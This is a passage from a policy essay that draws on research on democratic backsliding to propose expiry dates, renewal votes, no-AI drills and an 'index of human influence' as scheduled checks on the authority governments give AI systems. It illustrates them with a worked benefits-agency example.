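People who oppose an eroding government often disagree about how worried to be. *Alarm or Caution* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published four days before Hungary's election, describes three attitudes. Alarmists think democracy is in immediate danger and favour extraordinary measures such as general strikes. Cautioners want more evidence and keep to normal politics until they have it. Strategic alarmists agree with the alarmists about the danger but avoid the most disruptive methods, partly because they doubt the public would follow.

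Both alarm and caution can help a government gain power. Venezuela's opposition denounced a 2004 referendum as fraudulent and then struggled to persuade its own supporters to vote in local elections. It boycotted the next legislative election, and Chávez's party gained complete control of the legislature. In Türkiye in 2010, many cautious democrats voted for a package of 26 constitutional amendments because most of the amendments were welcome reforms, but several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists.

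Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on a shared reading of the threat may matter more than finding the correct one. Scheduled reviews reduce the need for that agreement. A cautioner can support a review without accusing anyone, and an alarmist gets a date by which everyone else has to look at the evidence. But if the alarmist is right that the danger is immediate, a review in three years will come too late.

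Winning one vote rarely restores democracy for long. Somer and McCoy identify 25 countries that have backslid since 1990. Only four had regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Kaufman reports that four of 13 countries that had removed a backsliding leader had returned to their earlier scores by 2024. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that nearly 90 percent of democratic turnarounds since 1994 did not last five years.

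Poland illustrates one reason. After Law and Justice lost power, its appointees kept their posts in the constitutional tribunal and other bodies, where they blocked the new government's reforms. In 2025 the party's candidate narrowly won the presidency, which has the power of veto. A legislature that withdrew an AI system's authority could face a comparable problem if the agency using it had already dismissed the people who used to do the work.

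Kaufman's evidence on resistance also bears on who should control a review. In 20 of the 22 backsliding countries he compares, the governing party had an absolute majority in the legislature. It lacked one in 10 of the 13 countries where populist leaders took office but democracy held. A government with a majority can keep an ordinary law by doing nothing. If the law has an expiry date, the government must win a new vote to keep it, and the rules can require some of its opponents to agree.

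### Four checks on AI

Governments could apply the same idea to the authority they give AI systems.

| Check | What happens on the date | What would be a clear violation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The system loses its authority unless the legislature renews it | Using the system after it expires |
| Renewal vote | Legislators or voters decide on that system alone | Skipping the vote or ignoring the result |
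| Drill | Staff run the service without AI | Cancelling the drill or hiding the results |
| Index of human influence | A statistics office publishes it, and a large fall forces a debate | Withholding the figure or refusing the debate |

Parliament used expiry dates to limit the crown's control of the army. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament gave that consent in Mutiny Acts, which usually lasted about a year and allowed officers to court-martial soldiers for mutiny and desertion. A king who wanted a disciplined army therefore had to keep summoning Parliament. This probably constrained kings more reliably than a general promise not to misuse the army would have.

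As an example of how the checks would fit together, suppose a law lets the benefits agency described earlier use AI to decide claims until 30 June 2030 and requires a new vote every three years after that. The agency handles a million claims a year and refuses 200,000 of them.

In 2029 an independent auditor picks 1,000 refusals at random and asks experienced officials to decide them again without seeing the system's answers. If the officials approve 80 of them, the agency is probably refusing about 16,000 people a year who should be paid. Each of those people knows only about her own case. The audit turns their experiences into one public number, much as the vote count does in Fearon's model.

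That autumn the agency also switches the system off in one region for two weeks. It publishes how many claims its officials decided, how long people waited and how many mistakes the officials made. If nobody in the office remembers how to assess a claim, legislators learn this before they vote, while there is still time to train people.

In spring 2030 the legislature holds a separate vote on renewing this system, so the government cannot hide the renewal among popular measures, as Türkiye's government did with its court reforms. Renewal requires the votes of 60 percent of legislators, which in most years would include some of the opposition. The date is known years ahead, so claimants' groups, the officials' union and the company that supplies the system can prepare for it.

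The law must also limit the harm a lapse would cause. Legislators would be afraid to let the authority expire if that would stop a million people's payments. Suppose that after a lapse the system may still approve claims but only officials may refuse them. As calculated earlier, the agency would need about 20 full-time officials. If it had kept only five, about 150,000 claims would be waiting after a year, so the law should require the agency to keep enough trained staff.

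If the agency were still using AI to refuse claims on 1 July 2030 without a renewal, it would have crossed a bright line. Anyone refused this way could prove the violation with a dated letter, and nobody would first have to decide how much automation was too much.

Scheduled checks suit governments better than private firms, because most firms don't need permission to keep using AI. A government can still set dates for checks in the contracts and licences it issues. For example, a city could license a company to run city buses with AI for three years, and require the company to run some routes with human drivers for a week before the licence is renewed.

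### When scheduled checks fail

Renewals can become routine. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress gave several new surveillance powers expiry dates, then repeatedly renewed them with few changes. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse and the next day passed a law to end the bulk collection. The expiry date made a difference once people had learned how the power was being used. Regular audits are meant to provide such information without a leak.

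Companies that supply AI systems will also lobby at every renewal because a whole contract is at stake, while most claimants have little time or money to spend on the question. Frequent votes could therefore favour the supplier. Less frequent votes would reduce this advantage but leave mistakes in place for longer.

Using an index leads to arguments about measurement. Kaufman finds four recoveries from backsliding using the liberal democracy scores of V-Dem, a research project. Somer and McCoy use the same scores and also find four, but they define backsliding differently, and the two lists have no country in common. Somer and McCoy count Poland as recovered, while Kaufman does not, giving it a score of 0.62 in 2024, down from 0.82 before Law and Justice took office.

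An index of human influence would be even harder to agree on. It might combine the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work with the share of public services that passed their last drill. Suppose both measures start at 100, the first falls to 80, the second rises to 110, and the legislature must hold a debate if the index drops below 90. With equal weights the index is 95, and no debate is required. If the tax measure counts three times as much, the index is 87.5, and a debate is required. Whoever sets the weights could decide whether a debate happens. Legislators could avoid this by publishing the measures separately and requiring a debate when any one of them falls by a fixed amount.

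The most serious limit is that voters may come to depend on the system under review. If it has paid them within minutes for ten years, they might refuse to give it up, even if they disliked what it had done to their influence over the state. Their vote also has force only if they can still make a government obey it. In the earlier illustration, where the cost of a challenge grew by 25 percent a year, resistance stopped being worthwhile after year 8. Reviews every three years would fall in years 3, 6 and 9, so voters could credibly threaten to resist only at the first two. If the cost grew by 50 percent a year, they could do so only at the first.

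This is a reason to hold the first reviews early and close together, perhaps every year while the system handles only a small share of claims. Legislators will find the early votes tedious, because little will have gone wrong. But the agency will still have staff who know how to handle claims, so legislators will realistically be able to refuse renewal.
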